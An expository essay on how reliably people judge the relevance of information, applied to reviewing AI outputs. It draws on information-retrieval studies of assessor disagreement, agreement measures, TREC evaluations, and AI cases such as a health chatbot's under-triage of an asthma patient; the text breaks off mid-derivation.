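# Can humans reliably judge whether an AI considered the right information?

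## What is being judged when a reviewer asks whether an AI considered the right information?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) usually means that a person checks a system's output before anyone relies on it, or grades the output so that developers can use the grade in training. The reviewer assesses the answer itself and also whether the system considered the facts that matter. Senior doctors and lawyers routinely make this second judgment about their juniors' work. Much of the evidence on how reliable such judgments are comes from information science, where researchers since the 1950s have asked people which documents are relevant to a request and compared their answers.

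### An asthma patient and a chatbot

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the details of invented patients to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot for the public, and asked how urgently each patient should seek care. One patient is 36, has asthma and has been wheezing for 12 hours. Using a rescue inhaler four times has helped only partly. Oxygen saturation is 93–94%. Peak flow, the fastest rate at which the patient can blow air out, is 320 litres a minute, compared with a personal best of 520. The pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood (pCO2) is slightly high, at 46 mmHg.

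High pCO2 with low peak flow and low oxygen points to impending respiratory failure, and the physicians who set the correct answers assigned the case to the emergency department. In 13 of 16 runs, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender, the chatbot recommended something less urgent. The quoted runs all ended with advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The chatbot's stated reasons were similar: the patient could speak in full sentences and was not using the accessory muscles, the neck and chest muscles people use when breathing becomes difficult.

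A reviewer checking one of these answers first has to find out which inputs it depended on, which is called attribution. The prompt capped the explanation at 150 words, so pCO2 could have influenced the advice without being mentioned. A mention is also weak evidence that an input affected the advice. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Ramaswamy describes an asthma scenario in which the explanation identified early signs of respiratory failure but the advice was still to wait. The researchers also ran the case without the measurements and examination findings, leaving only symptoms and history. The advice was not urgent enough in 15 of 16 runs, compared with 13 of 16 when that information was included. The measurements therefore seem to have changed the advice very little, though 16 runs of one case are thin evidence. A reviewer with only one answer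 to check could not make this comparison.

Relevance is how far a piece of information bears on a given question or task for a given person. The chatbot's stated reasons are fairly relevant, because whether an asthma patient can finish a sentence bears on how bad the attack is.

The last thing to judge is completeness, or whether anything important is missing. The quoted passages mention neither pCO2 nor peak flow, although the paper includes only extracts and the full explanations may have mentioned them. To notice such a gap, a reviewer must already know, or work out, that those two numbers matter, because nothing in the text shows that they are missing.

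Medical advice from AI often has gaps. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) scored 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on consultation cases and found that omissions made up more than 80% of severe errors. They counted omitted actions, such as a test the answer should have recommended, rather than omitted facts. Their automatic grader was strict about actions that an answer implied but didn't state, so the share may be somewhat high. Still, nearly every model did worse at including needed actions than at avoiding wrong ones.

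Courts and regulators divide the question in much the same way. In *State Farm* (1983), the US Supreme Court ruled that a road-safety agency had acted arbitrarily when it dropped a rule on passive restraints in cars without an adequate explanation. Under the test from that case, which Pierce (2026) quotes, a court asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors, relied on factors Congress had not intended it to consider, or "entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem".

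The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies a similar idea to software that advises clinicians. Such software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves, among other conditions. In its nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency asks developers to identify the inputs and explain their relevance, without leaving out material information. The agency considers that software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for the review.

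### Why look at the grounds at all

Reviewers examine the grounds for an answer partly because they often can't tell whether the answer is right. A legal opinion, for example, may not be tested in court for years, if ever. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, starts from the case of a model that knows more about the task than the people rating it. The raters may be unable to see the true quality of its outputs at the time, as when they can't tell whether computer code will run. Developers still use their ratings as training signals. The institute uses "scalable oversight" to mean the problem of rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge it.

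A rater who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge whether the system considered the right information. For example, someone may know which facts matter to a diagnosis without being able to make the diagnosis. But this helps only if people judge relevance more reliably than they judge answers, and we cannot assume they do.

The other reason to check what an AI considered is that it can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined 10,734 reasoning traces from small language models and found flawed reasoning behind 50–69% of the correct final answers, depending on the model. Larger models do this less often, but they still do it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models notice falsified definitions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 96.1% of them with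 its reasoning mode on and 96.2% with it off. Despite the nearly equal scores, its reasons were almost always correct with reasoning mode on, while some were wrong with it off.

Irrelevant information can also mislead a model without any visible sign in its answer. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a field experiment in which researchers added a red herring to some versions of the questions on a graduate economics exam. Accuracy and correct reasoning fell sharply with the red herring, but the derivations were complete, and the final answer followed from the reasoning shown 85% of the time, compared with 86% without it. A reviewer who checks only whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning would pass most of these answers.

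Machine-learning researchers draw a related distinction between process supervision, which rewards each step of the reasoning, and outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) found that process supervision worked significantly better on competition mathematics. One reason they gave is that outcome supervision also rewards solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning.

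Mathematics is an easier case than most, however. Uesato and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, expected that rewarding correct answers would encourage correct reasoning more strongly there than in other domains. Mathematical reasoning also tends to follow clear steps, and its errors are fairly unambiguous. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it as an open question whether process supervision carries over to fields such as medicine and law. Outcomes in those fields often arrive late, so checking the grounds for an answer would be most useful there, but there is also the least reason to assume that such checks work.

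### What relevance means in information science

Saracevic (2007), in Part II of a long review titled *Relevance*, treats relevance as a relation. Some information is relevant *to* something, such as a question, a task or a person's state of knowledge, and it is relevant in some particular respect. People can also grade how strong the relation is. Three of the kinds that Saracevic distinguishes matter most for reviewing an AI's work:

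- Topical relevance relates the subject of the information to the subject of the question. Everything on the asthma patient's chart about breathing has it, and so does an encyclopedia article on asthma.
- Cognitive relevance, or pertinence, relates information to what a person already knows and can understand. A pCO2 of 46 tells a lung specialist a good deal and most patients nothing.
- Situational relevance, or utility, relates information to the decision at hand. The same reading helps to settle whether the patient should go to hospital tonight.

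The review also covers system relevance, which a search algorithm computes from a query, and affective relevance, which concerns a person's goals and emotions. A reviewer who asks whether an AI considered the "right" information nearly always means situational relevance. Most of the experimental evidence concerns topical relevance, which is easier to define and test.

A relevance judgment is a recorded verdict on whether, or how strongly, one item is relevant to one question. An assessor is a person who makes such judgments. Mizzaro (1997), in *Relevance*, adds that the verdict depends on who the judge is, when they judge, and what information they have. For example, an assessor may judge a document from a surrogate, such as its title or abstract. The question also takes several forms. A person has a problem, perceives it as an information need, puts that need into words as a request, and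 types a query into a system, and something can get lost at each step.

Both points apply to AI review. A reviewer who reads a model's summary of the evidence is judging from a surrogate. A patient who asks what some test results mean may have a problem they did not state in the request.

### The test collection

To compare search systems fairly, researchers use a test collection. It consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of questions (often with a description of what the asker wants to know) and judgments of which documents are relevant to which questions. The researchers run every system on the same questions, score the results against the judgments and rank the systems by their average scores.

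In an early evaluation, Lesk and Salton had eight people pose 48 queries to a collection of 1,268 abstracts and judge the abstracts against their own queries, which made about 61,000 pairings of query and abstract (Saracevic 2007, Part III). Nobody can judge every pairing in a large collection. So at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of such evaluations, one assessor per question judges only items that the competing systems retrieved. This is called pooling.

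According to Saracevic, the method rests on five postulates about relevance, with a sixth where people have judged only a sample of the collection:

1. Relevance is topical. A match of subject is all that counts.
2. It is binary, so that every relevant item is as relevant as every other.
3. Items are independent, and an assessor can judge each one without regard to the rest or to the order in which they appear.
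4. Judgments are stable over time.
5. Judgments are consistent between assessors, or at any rate their inconsistency has no appreciable effect on how systems rank.
6. The judgments are complete, in that the sample contains all the relevant items.

Saracevic concludes from the experiments that none of the first five postulates holds. He does not dismiss the method, though, because researchers who worked with these simplified postulates went on to build much better search systems.

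The asthma case shows how the postulates fail. A pCO2 of 46 is barely above the normal range and might not alarm anyone on its own, but it is alarming beside a low peak flow. Independence therefore fails, because an assessor who judged each finding separately would underrate the pCO2. Stability fails too, because the same reading would mean something else after an hour of treatment. The study's procedure suggests that consistency also fails, since its three physicians classified each case independently and then settled on a consensus, which would have been unnecessary if physicians always agreed.

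The sixth postulate matters most for oversight. Someone who uses a test collection assumes that its list of relevant items is complete. A reviewer who asks whether an AI missed anything has no such list and is trying to work out what belongs on it.

### Precision, recall, overlap and kappa

Precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant items that were selected. Both measures date from a 1955 proposal that called precision "relevance". Wu and colleagues apply them to medical advice, where low precision reflects wrong recommendations and low recall reflects omissions.

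Recall is harder to measure because it requires a count of everything relevant, including what the system failed to select. Wu and colleagues obtained that count by having three physicians rate each of 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases. The actions came from suggestions by eight language models, so anything all eight overlooked is probably missing from the list.

Both measures need an answer key, which is some person's judgment. Suppose two assessors, A and B, read the same 100 documents. Each marks 20 as relevant, but only 12 documents are marked by both.

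| | B: relevant | B: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: relevant | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| A: not relevant | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

A and B gave the same verdict on 12 + 72 = 84 documents, so their raw agreement is 84%. Most of that agreement comes from the 72 documents that neither judged relevant. Overlap leaves those out and divides the number of documents both judged relevant by the number at least one did, which gives 12/28, or 0.43.

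Kappa deals with the problem differently, by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce. If A and B had each picked 20 documents at random, they would both have said "relevant" 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time and both "not relevant" 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and

kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50.

The assessors got halfway from chance (0) to perfect agreement (1).

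The mix of documents affects these figures differently. Adding 900 documents that both assessors reject at a glance raises raw agreement to 98.4% and kappa to 0.59, although the assessors are no better at recognising relevant documents. Overlap stays at 0.43. A high agreement figure therefore means little unless we know how many of the cases were easy.

If B's judgments are used as the answer key, 12 of A's 20 choices are correct, so A's precision is 60%. A also found 12 of the 20 documents B judged relevant, so A's recall is 60% too. Yet A may be just as competent as B. If an AI system considered exactly the 20 facts A would have chosen, B would think it had missed eight important facts and relied on eight that didn't matter.

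Agreement can be much higher when the question is narrower. In the study by Wu and colleagues, physicians checked whether an AI's answer contained particular actions from a prepared list, so they didn't have to decide what mattered. Their average kappa was 0.784, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. When assessors have to decide for themselves what matters, agreement seems to be around 30%, by Saracevic's reading of the experiments. If two assessors mark equally many documents and their overlap is 0.30, one has only 46% precision and 46% recall when measured against the other.

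## How much do people disagree about what is relevant, and why?

The first attempt to compare search systems by human judgments of relevance collapsed because the judges could not agree. Saracevic (2008) describes it in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, drawing on a 1956 report by Gull. Two organisations wanted to know whose indexing method worked better. The Armed Services Technical Information Agency used subject headings, while a company called Documentation Inc. used "uniterms", single index terms that searchers could combine. Each team indexed the same 15,000 documents and searched them for the same 98 requests. The teams then judged separately which of the retrieved documents were relevant, and their judgments differed widely. They reviewed each other's choices and accepted some of them, but their final rate of agreement was only 30.9%.

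Both teams had a system to defend, so the 30.9% figure is a poor guide to how much disinterested people would disagree. It is also the only usable number, because the document counts in Saracevic's account contradict each other. TREC's practice of using one assessor per question, which grew out of this failure, avoids such disputes but also hides the disagreement.

### What the experiments found

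Saracevic collects nearly all the experiments that measured how consistently people judge relevance. In one of the largest, Rees and Schultz (1967) asked 153 people to judge how relevant 16 documents on diabetes were to each of three stages of a real research project. Agreement within each professional group was as follows.

| Group | People | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical experts who did research | 14 | 58% |
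| Medical experts who did not | 14 | 56% |
| Scientists | 29 | 55% |
| Hospital residents | 25 | 51% |
| Medical students | 29 | 50% |
| Medical librarians who did searches | 21 | 44% |
| Medical librarians who did not | 21 | 40% |

Knowledge of the subject seems to help, but the gap between the best and worst groups is only 18 points, and the best group is far from consensus.

Cuadra and Katter (1967) found less benefit from training. They had 230 psychology students, at four levels of experience, rate how relevant nine journal abstracts were to eight short statements of what someone wanted to know. From the least to the most experienced level, the correlations between judges were .41, .41, .49 and .44, so the most experienced students agreed slightly less than those one level below them. These numbers can't be compared with the percentages from the diabetes study, because a correlation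 measures whether two people's ratings rise and fall together.

Shaw and colleagues (1991) compared four sets of judgments about the relevance of 1,239 cystic fibrosis documents to 100 queries. One set came from the researcher who wrote the queries, and the others came from nine other researchers, four postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Overall agreement between the sets was 40%.

Sormunen (2002) had nine master's students re-judge 5,271 documents from 38 TREC questions. TREC's assessors had given yes-or-no verdicts, but the students used four grades. The students rejected 25% of the documents TREC had accepted and rated another 36% only marginally relevant. They accepted 1% of the documents TREC had rejected.

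How much of this counts as disagreement depends on how relevant a document must be to count as relevant. *Relatively Relevant* (Sanderson, Scholer and Turpin, 2010) reports that TREC tells its assessors to accept a document if it contains any information they would use in a report on the topic, so a marginally relevant document can pass. The 36% may therefore reflect a finer scale rather than disagreement, but the 25% is harder to explain that way.

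Saracevic gives 3.5% as the lowest overlap on record, but this figure measures how often searchers found the same relevant articles, not how often people agreed on what was relevant. It comes from a study of the medical database MEDLINE by Haynes and colleagues (1990). Three groups searched for articles on the same 78 clinical problems: the doctors who had originally asked, 13 physicians with experience of searching, and three librarians. A physician with expertise in the topic judged the results. Of the 1,525 relevant articles, only 53 had been retrieved by all three groups.

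An article could be missing from that list of 53 because one group never found it, even if nobody doubted that it was relevant. The 3.5% therefore measures how often three searches found the same relevant article, and it is weak evidence of whether assessors who read the same article would agree. Saracevic and Kantor (1988) also found little overlap between searches. Five professional searchers each worked on the same 40 questions, and the overlap in the relevant documents they retrieved was 18%.

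### How far the numbers can be compared

Saracevic generalises from this evidence that experts agree with each other more than non-experts do, and that their overlap can reach 80% or more under laboratory conditions. He adds that non-experts accept more items as relevant, and that each additional judge shrinks the set of items that everyone accepts.

In TREC data that Voorhees collected, two assessors re-judged documents that an original assessor had judged. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reports that the original assessor's overlap was 0.42 with one of them and 0.49 with the other. The overlap among all three was only 0.30. If a panel of reviewers has to agree unanimously on what an AI system should have considered, a larger panel will produce a shorter list, whether or not the items it drops are important.

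Even these overlaps are probably too high. The additional assessors re-judged about 91% of the documents that the original assessor had accepted, but only about 14% of those the original assessor had rejected. They therefore had few chances to accept a document the original assessor had rejected, which would have lowered the overlap. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* corrects for this and estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the two pairs.

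Saracevic warns that the experiments' results are "hardly comparable" and that readers should treat the generalisations as hypotheses. The experiments used different materials, scales and measures. For instance, the 68% reported by Janes and McKinney (1992) can't be compared directly with Gull's 30.9%, because it is a form of recall, which ignores anything that only the second group judged relevant. For assessors A and B in the earlier example, recall was 60% but overlap was only 43%. In addition, many of the judges were students, because students are cheap and easy to recruit.

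Agreement is also low on tasks other than judging relevance. In two studies of people assigning index terms to documents, average consistency ranged from 24% to about 50%, depending on the study and the measure. People choosing search terms for the same question are no more consistent. Saracevic concludes that people differ about as much in judging relevance as they do in other work with information.

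### Disagreeing with oneself

Some of the variation comes from the same person giving different answers on different occasions. Resnick and Savage (1964) asked 46 technical professionals which of 34 technical reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, and asked again a month later. Those who read the full documents agreed with their earlier judgments only 54% of the time. The figure was 61% for people who saw abstracts, 63% for titles and 70% for citations.

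Surprisingly, people were least consistent when they had the most to read. Perhaps a full document contains more reasons to judge it relevant or irrelevant, and a reader notices different ones each time. But each of the four groups had only about a dozen people, and some of them may have developed new interests during the month.

Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), tested professional assessors without running a new experiment. TREC's collections contain many near-identical documents, such as repeated newswire stories and copies of web pages on mirror sites. A single assessor usually judged both copies for the same question and should have given them the same verdict. The researchers used text similarity to find such pairs, then checked samples by hand and found that about 3% were not duplicates.

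Assessors contradicted themselves on 15% to 19% of the pairs, depending on the collection. On the largest collection, the share rose to 24% when the researchers also counted disagreements between "partially" and "highly" relevant. Because they included only pairs in which the assessor had judged at least one copy relevant, subtracting the yes-or-no contradiction rates from 1 gives the assessors' overlap with themselves, which was between 0.81 and 0.85.

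That is much better than the overlap between different people. Demeester, Aly and colleagues (2015) likewise report in *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* that, in one collection of web search results, assessors disagreed with each other much more than with themselves. However, an assessor working through a pile of documents may still remember the earlier copy of a document and the standard they applied to it, an advantage that someone returning after a month does not have.

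### Unclear questions

Two people can disagree about relevance because they are answering different questions, such as whether a page matches the query or whether it would help the person searching. In *Assessors Agreement*, Palotti, Zuccon and colleagues (2016) studied a test collection of health web pages, with queries written by people who had looked at images or videos of symptoms. For ringworm, one person typed "dry red and scaly feet in children" and another "dry feel with irritation". A page could match every word of the second query and be of no use to anyone with ringworm.

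The assessors also had a description of the case, and their task was to decide whether a page supported the correct diagnosis. Paid medical students did this, but unpaid medical students, who did the work as a class exercise with no training and little time, tended to judge pages against the words of the query. On the queries that they shared with each paid assessor, the unpaid students' average ratings ran from 0.49 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the paid assessors' averages ran from 0.02 to 0.38. Both groups were studying medicine, so a difference in medical knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap. Lack of training and time may have led the unpaid students to judge whether a page matched the query because that was easier than judging whether it supported the diagnosis.

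Scholer and colleagues tested whether longer questions make assessors more consistent, using TREC's first 100 questions, which averaged 60 words, compared with 20 to 30 in later years. Assessors contradicted themselves on 13% of duplicate pairs for the long questions, compared with 15% to 19% across the collections, but the researchers thought the difference was too small to attribute to length. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a finding that more detailed instructions did not reduce assessors' errors. Neither result settles whether more detailed questions would make different people agree more, since one person can misread a vague question the same way every time.

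Assessors contradict themselves far more on some questions than on others. Scholer and colleagues found more contradictions than chance would produce in about a quarter of the questions with enough duplicates to test. For those questions, the assessor contradicted themselves on 36% to 79% of duplicate pairs. An average agreement rate can therefore hide questions whose judgments are nearly worthless.

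### Different thresholds for "relevant enough"

Two assessors can rank documents in the same order, from most to least relevant, and still disagree about which ones are relevant, because one requires more relevance than the other. Suppose both rank 100 documents the same way, but one accepts the top 10 and the other the top 30. Their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33, about as low as the figures from the experiments.

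Two of the paid assessors in the health study disagreed in a similar way. On three queries that both judged, one gave an average rating of 0.01 and the other 0.27. Palotti and colleagues suggest that the difference came from pages about differential diagnosis, which list the conditions that could cause a symptom. One assessor thought such pages "somewhat relevant" and the other did not. Both positions are defensible. Two reviewers would disagree in the same way about what an AI had overlooked if one expected its answer to mention every plausible diagnosis and the other wanted only the likely ones.

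The duplicate documents also suggest that borderline relevance causes disagreement. On the two web collections, which used three grades, 82% and 72% of the contradictions were between "not relevant" and "partially relevant", while only about 7% on each were between "not relevant" and "highly relevant". Similarly, Vakkari and Sormunen (2004) found that students who ran their own searches identified 45% of the items that TREC's assessors had called relevant, but 83% of those that other assessors had rated highly relevant.

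This fits Saracevic's hypothesis that the items most people accept as relevant are also the ones they rate highest. If the hypothesis holds, a reviewer's complaint that an AI ignored a crucial fact deserves more trust than a complaint about a marginal one. But the evidence is mixed. Demeester and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which disagreement was especially strong at the top grades. People may agree that an item is useful but disagree about whether it is one of the best.

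### Expertise

The studies support choosing expert judges over lay ones, because experts agree with each other more and are harder to satisfy. Saracevic finds that people with less knowledge of a subject tend to give higher ratings. A lay reviewer may therefore credit an AI system with considering relevant information when the information only sounds relevant.

The diabetes study supports the first of these reasons and the psychology study supports it only weakly, but neither shows that the experts were right. People with the same training learn the same conventions about what to look for, so they would agree more even where the conventions are bad, and they might all miss an unusual but important fact.

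An assessor can also know the subject without knowing what the asker wants. An asthma specialist, for example, may not know that a particular patient cannot get to a hospital. Demeester and colleagues distinguish primary assessors, who wrote the question, from secondary assessors, who judge documents for somebody else's question. They cite research in which secondary assessors were less certain of their judgments. Most people who check an AI's work for others are secondary assessors.

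### Order effects and drifting standards

Judgments also depend on the order in which assessors see documents. In experiments from the late 1980s onwards, researchers showed people the same documents in different orders, for example from most to least relevant or the reverse. According to Saracevic's summary, people are more likely to judge documents relevant when they appear early, although order doesn't matter when there are only a few.

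TREC files preserve the order in which assessors saw documents, so researchers can count how many an assessor judged between two copies of the same document. In all five sets of collections that Scholer and colleagues examined, this number was higher on average when the assessor's two verdicts contradicted each other than when they matched, and the difference was statistically significant in three sets. In the clearest case, the average was 133 documents for contradictory verdicts and 32 for consistent ones.

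Sanderson and colleagues used these distances to separate careless slips from changes in the assessor's standard. Random slips should be equally likely at any distance, but if the standard shifts over time, contradictions should be more common between copies seen far apart. The table gives the average distance between copies on two collections of web pages, WT10g and GOV2.

| Verdicts on the two copies | WT10g | GOV2 |
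|---|---|---|
| Both the same | 207 | 165 |
| Not relevant and partially relevant | 510 | 237 |
| Partially relevant and highly relevant | 330 | 265 |
| Not relevant and highly relevant | 221 | 236 |

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that assessors' standards shift. Complete reversals on WT10g are an exception, since they occur almost the same distance apart as consistent verdicts, as one would expect from slips. This suggests that borderline judgments drift while extreme ones go wrong by accident, but it is far from proof, because there were only 22 complete reversals on WT10g in the later study and the pattern doesn't appear on GOV2.

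Forgetting may explain part of the drift. Assessors were more likely to judge two copies of a document consistently when they had seen other documents like it, particularly shortly before the second copy. The similar documents seem to have reminded them of their earlier decision. For one TREC collection, another group of people searched for documents and judged them as they went, which probably brought similar documents closer together. They contradicted themselves on 8% of duplicate pairs, compared with 16% for the assessors who followed TREC's fixed order.

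Assessors also tend to repeat their previous verdict. On GOV2 they accepted 20% of all documents but 42% of those that came straight after one they had accepted. Relevant documents may sit next to each other in the collection, so Scholer and colleagues looked at duplicates with conflicting verdicts. The probability of a "relevant" verdict on the second copy was 3.0% overall and 8.0% when the assessor had just accepted another document. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that TREC assessors might also become stricter after a run of acceptances, because they often help to write the questions and have a rough idea of how many relevant documents to expect.

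People's judgments of relevance can reasonably change as they learn more about a task and need different information, so not every change is an error. Smithson (1994) followed 22 graduate students as they worked on a semester-long report and found that 82% of the documents they considered relevant at the start were still relevant to them at the end. In a study of students preparing research proposals, the share of references they judged relevant fell from 23% in the first phase to 11% in the middle and was 13% at the end.

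### Mistakes or differences of view?

If most disagreement comes from error, better training and checking should reduce it, and it makes sense to ask which reviewer is right. If people hold different views about what is relevant, there may be no single correct list of what an AI should have considered.

Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that error explains much of the disagreement. They first show that low agreement doesn't prove that a question is a matter of opinion. Eleven people, most of them well-known lawyers or judges, judged without a ruler which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so each had a correct answer. Yet agreement between pairs of people ranged from 12% to 100%, and individual accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

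The game also shows that high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two players agreed completely because neither thought any letter was taller than it was wide. They judged 64% of the drawings correctly.

Grossman and Cormack examined legal document review, in which lawyers must find every document that is "responsive", meaning within the scope of the other side's request. They cite a study in which seven teams reviewed the same documents, and pairs of teams agreed on 66% to 85% of them. Their own data came from TREC's 2009 exercise on mock lawsuits. Reviewers coded documents according to written guidelines, the participating teams could appeal, and a senior lawyer known as the Topic Authority decided the appeals. The lawyer overturned 29% of the reviewers' "responsive" verdicts and 2.6% of their "non-responsive" ones. The share of "responsive" verdicts overturned was 60% for a request about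 a type of commodity transaction, but only 2.5% for one about fantasy football.

Grossman and Cormack examined a random sample of the overturned verdicts and asked whether a reasonable person could have decided either way. They considered more than 90% of the documents clear-cut. For a request about the destruction of records, for example, a document that referred to shredding documents was plainly responsive, while one with the phrase "rip it to shreds" was plainly not.

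This is good evidence that reviewers make many avoidable mistakes, but it doesn't show how much disagreement in general comes from error. As *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* points out, the teams appealed only verdicts they thought were indisputably wrong, so arguable cases were less likely to enter the sample. Grossman and Cormack also decided for themselves what was clear, and both had helped run the exercise whose answer key they were defending. The legal task also had written rules and a person with the authority to interpret them. A reviewer judging whether a chatbot considered the right facts about a patient often has neither.

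The duplicate documents offer another way to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from slips. If two assessors held the same view of a question and differed only through random lapses, comparing them would be like comparing one assessor with themselves, so their overlap should be around 0.8. Real pairs of TREC assessors had an overlap of between 0.3 and 0.5, so such lapses can't account for most of the disagreement. Some of the rest still comes from mistakes that duplicates don't reveal, because someone who misunderstands the question will make the same mistake on both copies.

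*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* looks at where disagreements fall. It gives each document a score, *s*, which is higher when more of the competing search systems ranked the document near the top. It then estimates the probability *p* that a second assessor will accept the document, with separate estimates for documents that the first assessor accepted and rejected:

p = e^(β₀ + β₁s) / (1 + e^(β₀ + β₁s))

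If β₁ is positive, the second assessor is more likely to accept documents that the systems ranked highly. For one question, among documents that the first assessor had accepted, β₀ was −2.1 and β₁ was 0.9. The second assessor therefore had an 11% chance of accepting a document with a score of 0 and a 65% chance of accepting one with a score of 3.

β₁ was positive in more than 80% of the estimates, and about 60% of those were statistically significant. Across the TREC questions that the additional assessors re-judged, a second assessor was almost certain to confirm a "relevant" verdict on a document that the systems ranked highly. For a low-ranked document, the second assessor was as likely to overturn the verdict as to confirm it. In the rare cases where the first assessor had rejected a highly ranked document, the second was very likely to accept it.

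Disagreement is thus concentrated on documents where an assessor's judgment conflicts with the search systems' rankings, so lapses that are equally likely on every document can't explain it. But when most systems rank a document low and an assessor judges it relevant, the assessor may still have made a mistake that the next one corrects. Or the document's relevance may be hard to see, for example because it rests on a single sentence or an indirect connection, and assessors may reasonably differ about whether that is enough. According to the paper, nobody knows how much disagreement comes from inattention, from different ideas of relevance or from different thresholds.

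The second explanation matters for oversight because an AI system may use a fact whose relevance isn't obvious. A reviewer who rejects that fact as irrelevant could be correcting an error or missing a good reason to use it, and we couldn't tell which just from knowing that another reviewer disagreed.

Saracevic suggests that a collection may contain several different sets of documents relevant to the same question, with each person choosing one set. If so, two reviewers could draw up different lists of what an AI should have considered, and both lists could be adequate.

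Demeester and colleagues propose a way to use relevance judgments without first deciding who is right. They use an assessor's grade to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen user would find the item relevant. The estimate comes from a limited set of documents that two assessors have judged. It accounts for both mistakes and differences of opinion, but it predicts users' views only if the assessors can, on average, put themselves in the users' position.

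## If assessors disagree, why do comparisons between systems stay stable?

People who test search systems mostly want to know which system is best, and assessors may not need to agree for that. Replacing one assessor with another changes the systems' scores but usually not their order. If the same is true for reviewers of AI, a developer could learn which version of a model takes better account of the relevant facts, even though the reviewers would each list different facts. Whether it is true depends on why the order of search systems is so stable.

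### The early experiments

Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance assessments and retrieval system evaluation*, tested whether disagreement between assessors changes how search techniques rank. Eight people judged 1,268 abstracts against their own queries. Each person also judged the abstracts against six queries written by someone else, so every query had two sets of judgments. According to Saracevic, agreement between the two sets was only 30%. Lesk and Salton then scored three search techniques four times, using the query writers' judgments, the other people's judgments, the abstracts that both had accepted, and the abstracts that either had accepted. The order of the three techniques was stable. But there are only six possible orders for three techniques, so this result alone is fairly weak evidence.

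The Cranfield II tests, which Cleverdon led at a British aeronautics college in the 1960s, compared "index languages", or systems of terms for describing documents. Single words taken from the documents did best, which almost nobody had expected, and critics argued that the way the project obtained its relevance judgments had influenced the results. To check this, Cleverdon had three experts in aerodynamics separately re-judge the documents retrieved for 42 questions, and used each expert's judgments to rank 19 index languages again. *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests* (Cleverdon, 1970) reports that the new rankings correlated with the original at .92, .92 and .94, where 1 would mean an identical order, and that single words still did best.

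Saracevic describes two other studies with less consistent results. Kazhdan (1979) compared one expert's judgments with those of a group of 30 and found that seven ways of representing documents ranked in the same order, with one exception. Wallis and Thom (1996) compared two techniques on seven queries and found that the order depended on whose judgments they used. However, the two techniques had similar scores, so a few different judgments could have reversed their order.

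### Voorhees's experiment

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) reports the best-known test, which is much larger. It used the questions from TREC-4, the fourth in a series of conferences run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The person who wrote each question had judged its documents, and two other assessors re-judged up to 200 of the documents the writer had accepted and up to 200 the writer had rejected. There were 14 assessors in all, according to NIST's slide *Experiment 1*. The overlap among the three assessors who judged the same documents was only 0.30.

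Each question had three assessors, and any one assessor's verdicts could serve as its answer key. A full key might use the author's verdicts for the first question and the second assessor's for the next. The 48 questions that Voorhees kept give 3⁴⁸ possible keys, or about 8 × 10²², any of which TREC might have ended up with if it had given the questions to different people. Voorhees ranked the 33 participating systems with each of 100,000 randomly chosen keys. Voorhees also tried keys that contained every document any assessor had accepted, or only those that all of them had accepted.

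The score was mean average precision. For each relevant document, it takes the precision of the system's list down to that document, or zero if the system didn't find it. It averages these values over the relevant documents for each question, then over all questions.

Voorhees compared pairs of rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the number of system pairs in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. NIST's *Consistency* reports a mean tau of .938. Since 33 systems form 528 pairs, a tau of .938 means that about 16 pairs, or 3%, were in opposite orders.

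The second part of the study used assessors with a different background, a University of Waterloo team that had judged more than 13,000 documents for the 50 questions of TREC-6 while preparing its own entry. The team's verdicts overlapped with the official ones by only 33%, yet the order of 74 systems was again stable. NIST reports similar results with other questions and measures, and with verdicts from groups instead of individuals.

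### Why errors cancel out

Suppose that a fraction *p* of the documents a system returns are truly relevant. An assessor gets each verdict wrong with probability *e*, whatever the document and whichever system returned it. The assessor then accepts all the relevant documents except a share *e*, and also accepts a share *e* of the irrelevant ones. The measured precision is therefore

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

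If the assessor is wrong 20% of the time, a system with a true precision of 0.60 scores 0.56, and one with a true precision of 0.50 scores 0.50. The better system still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06.

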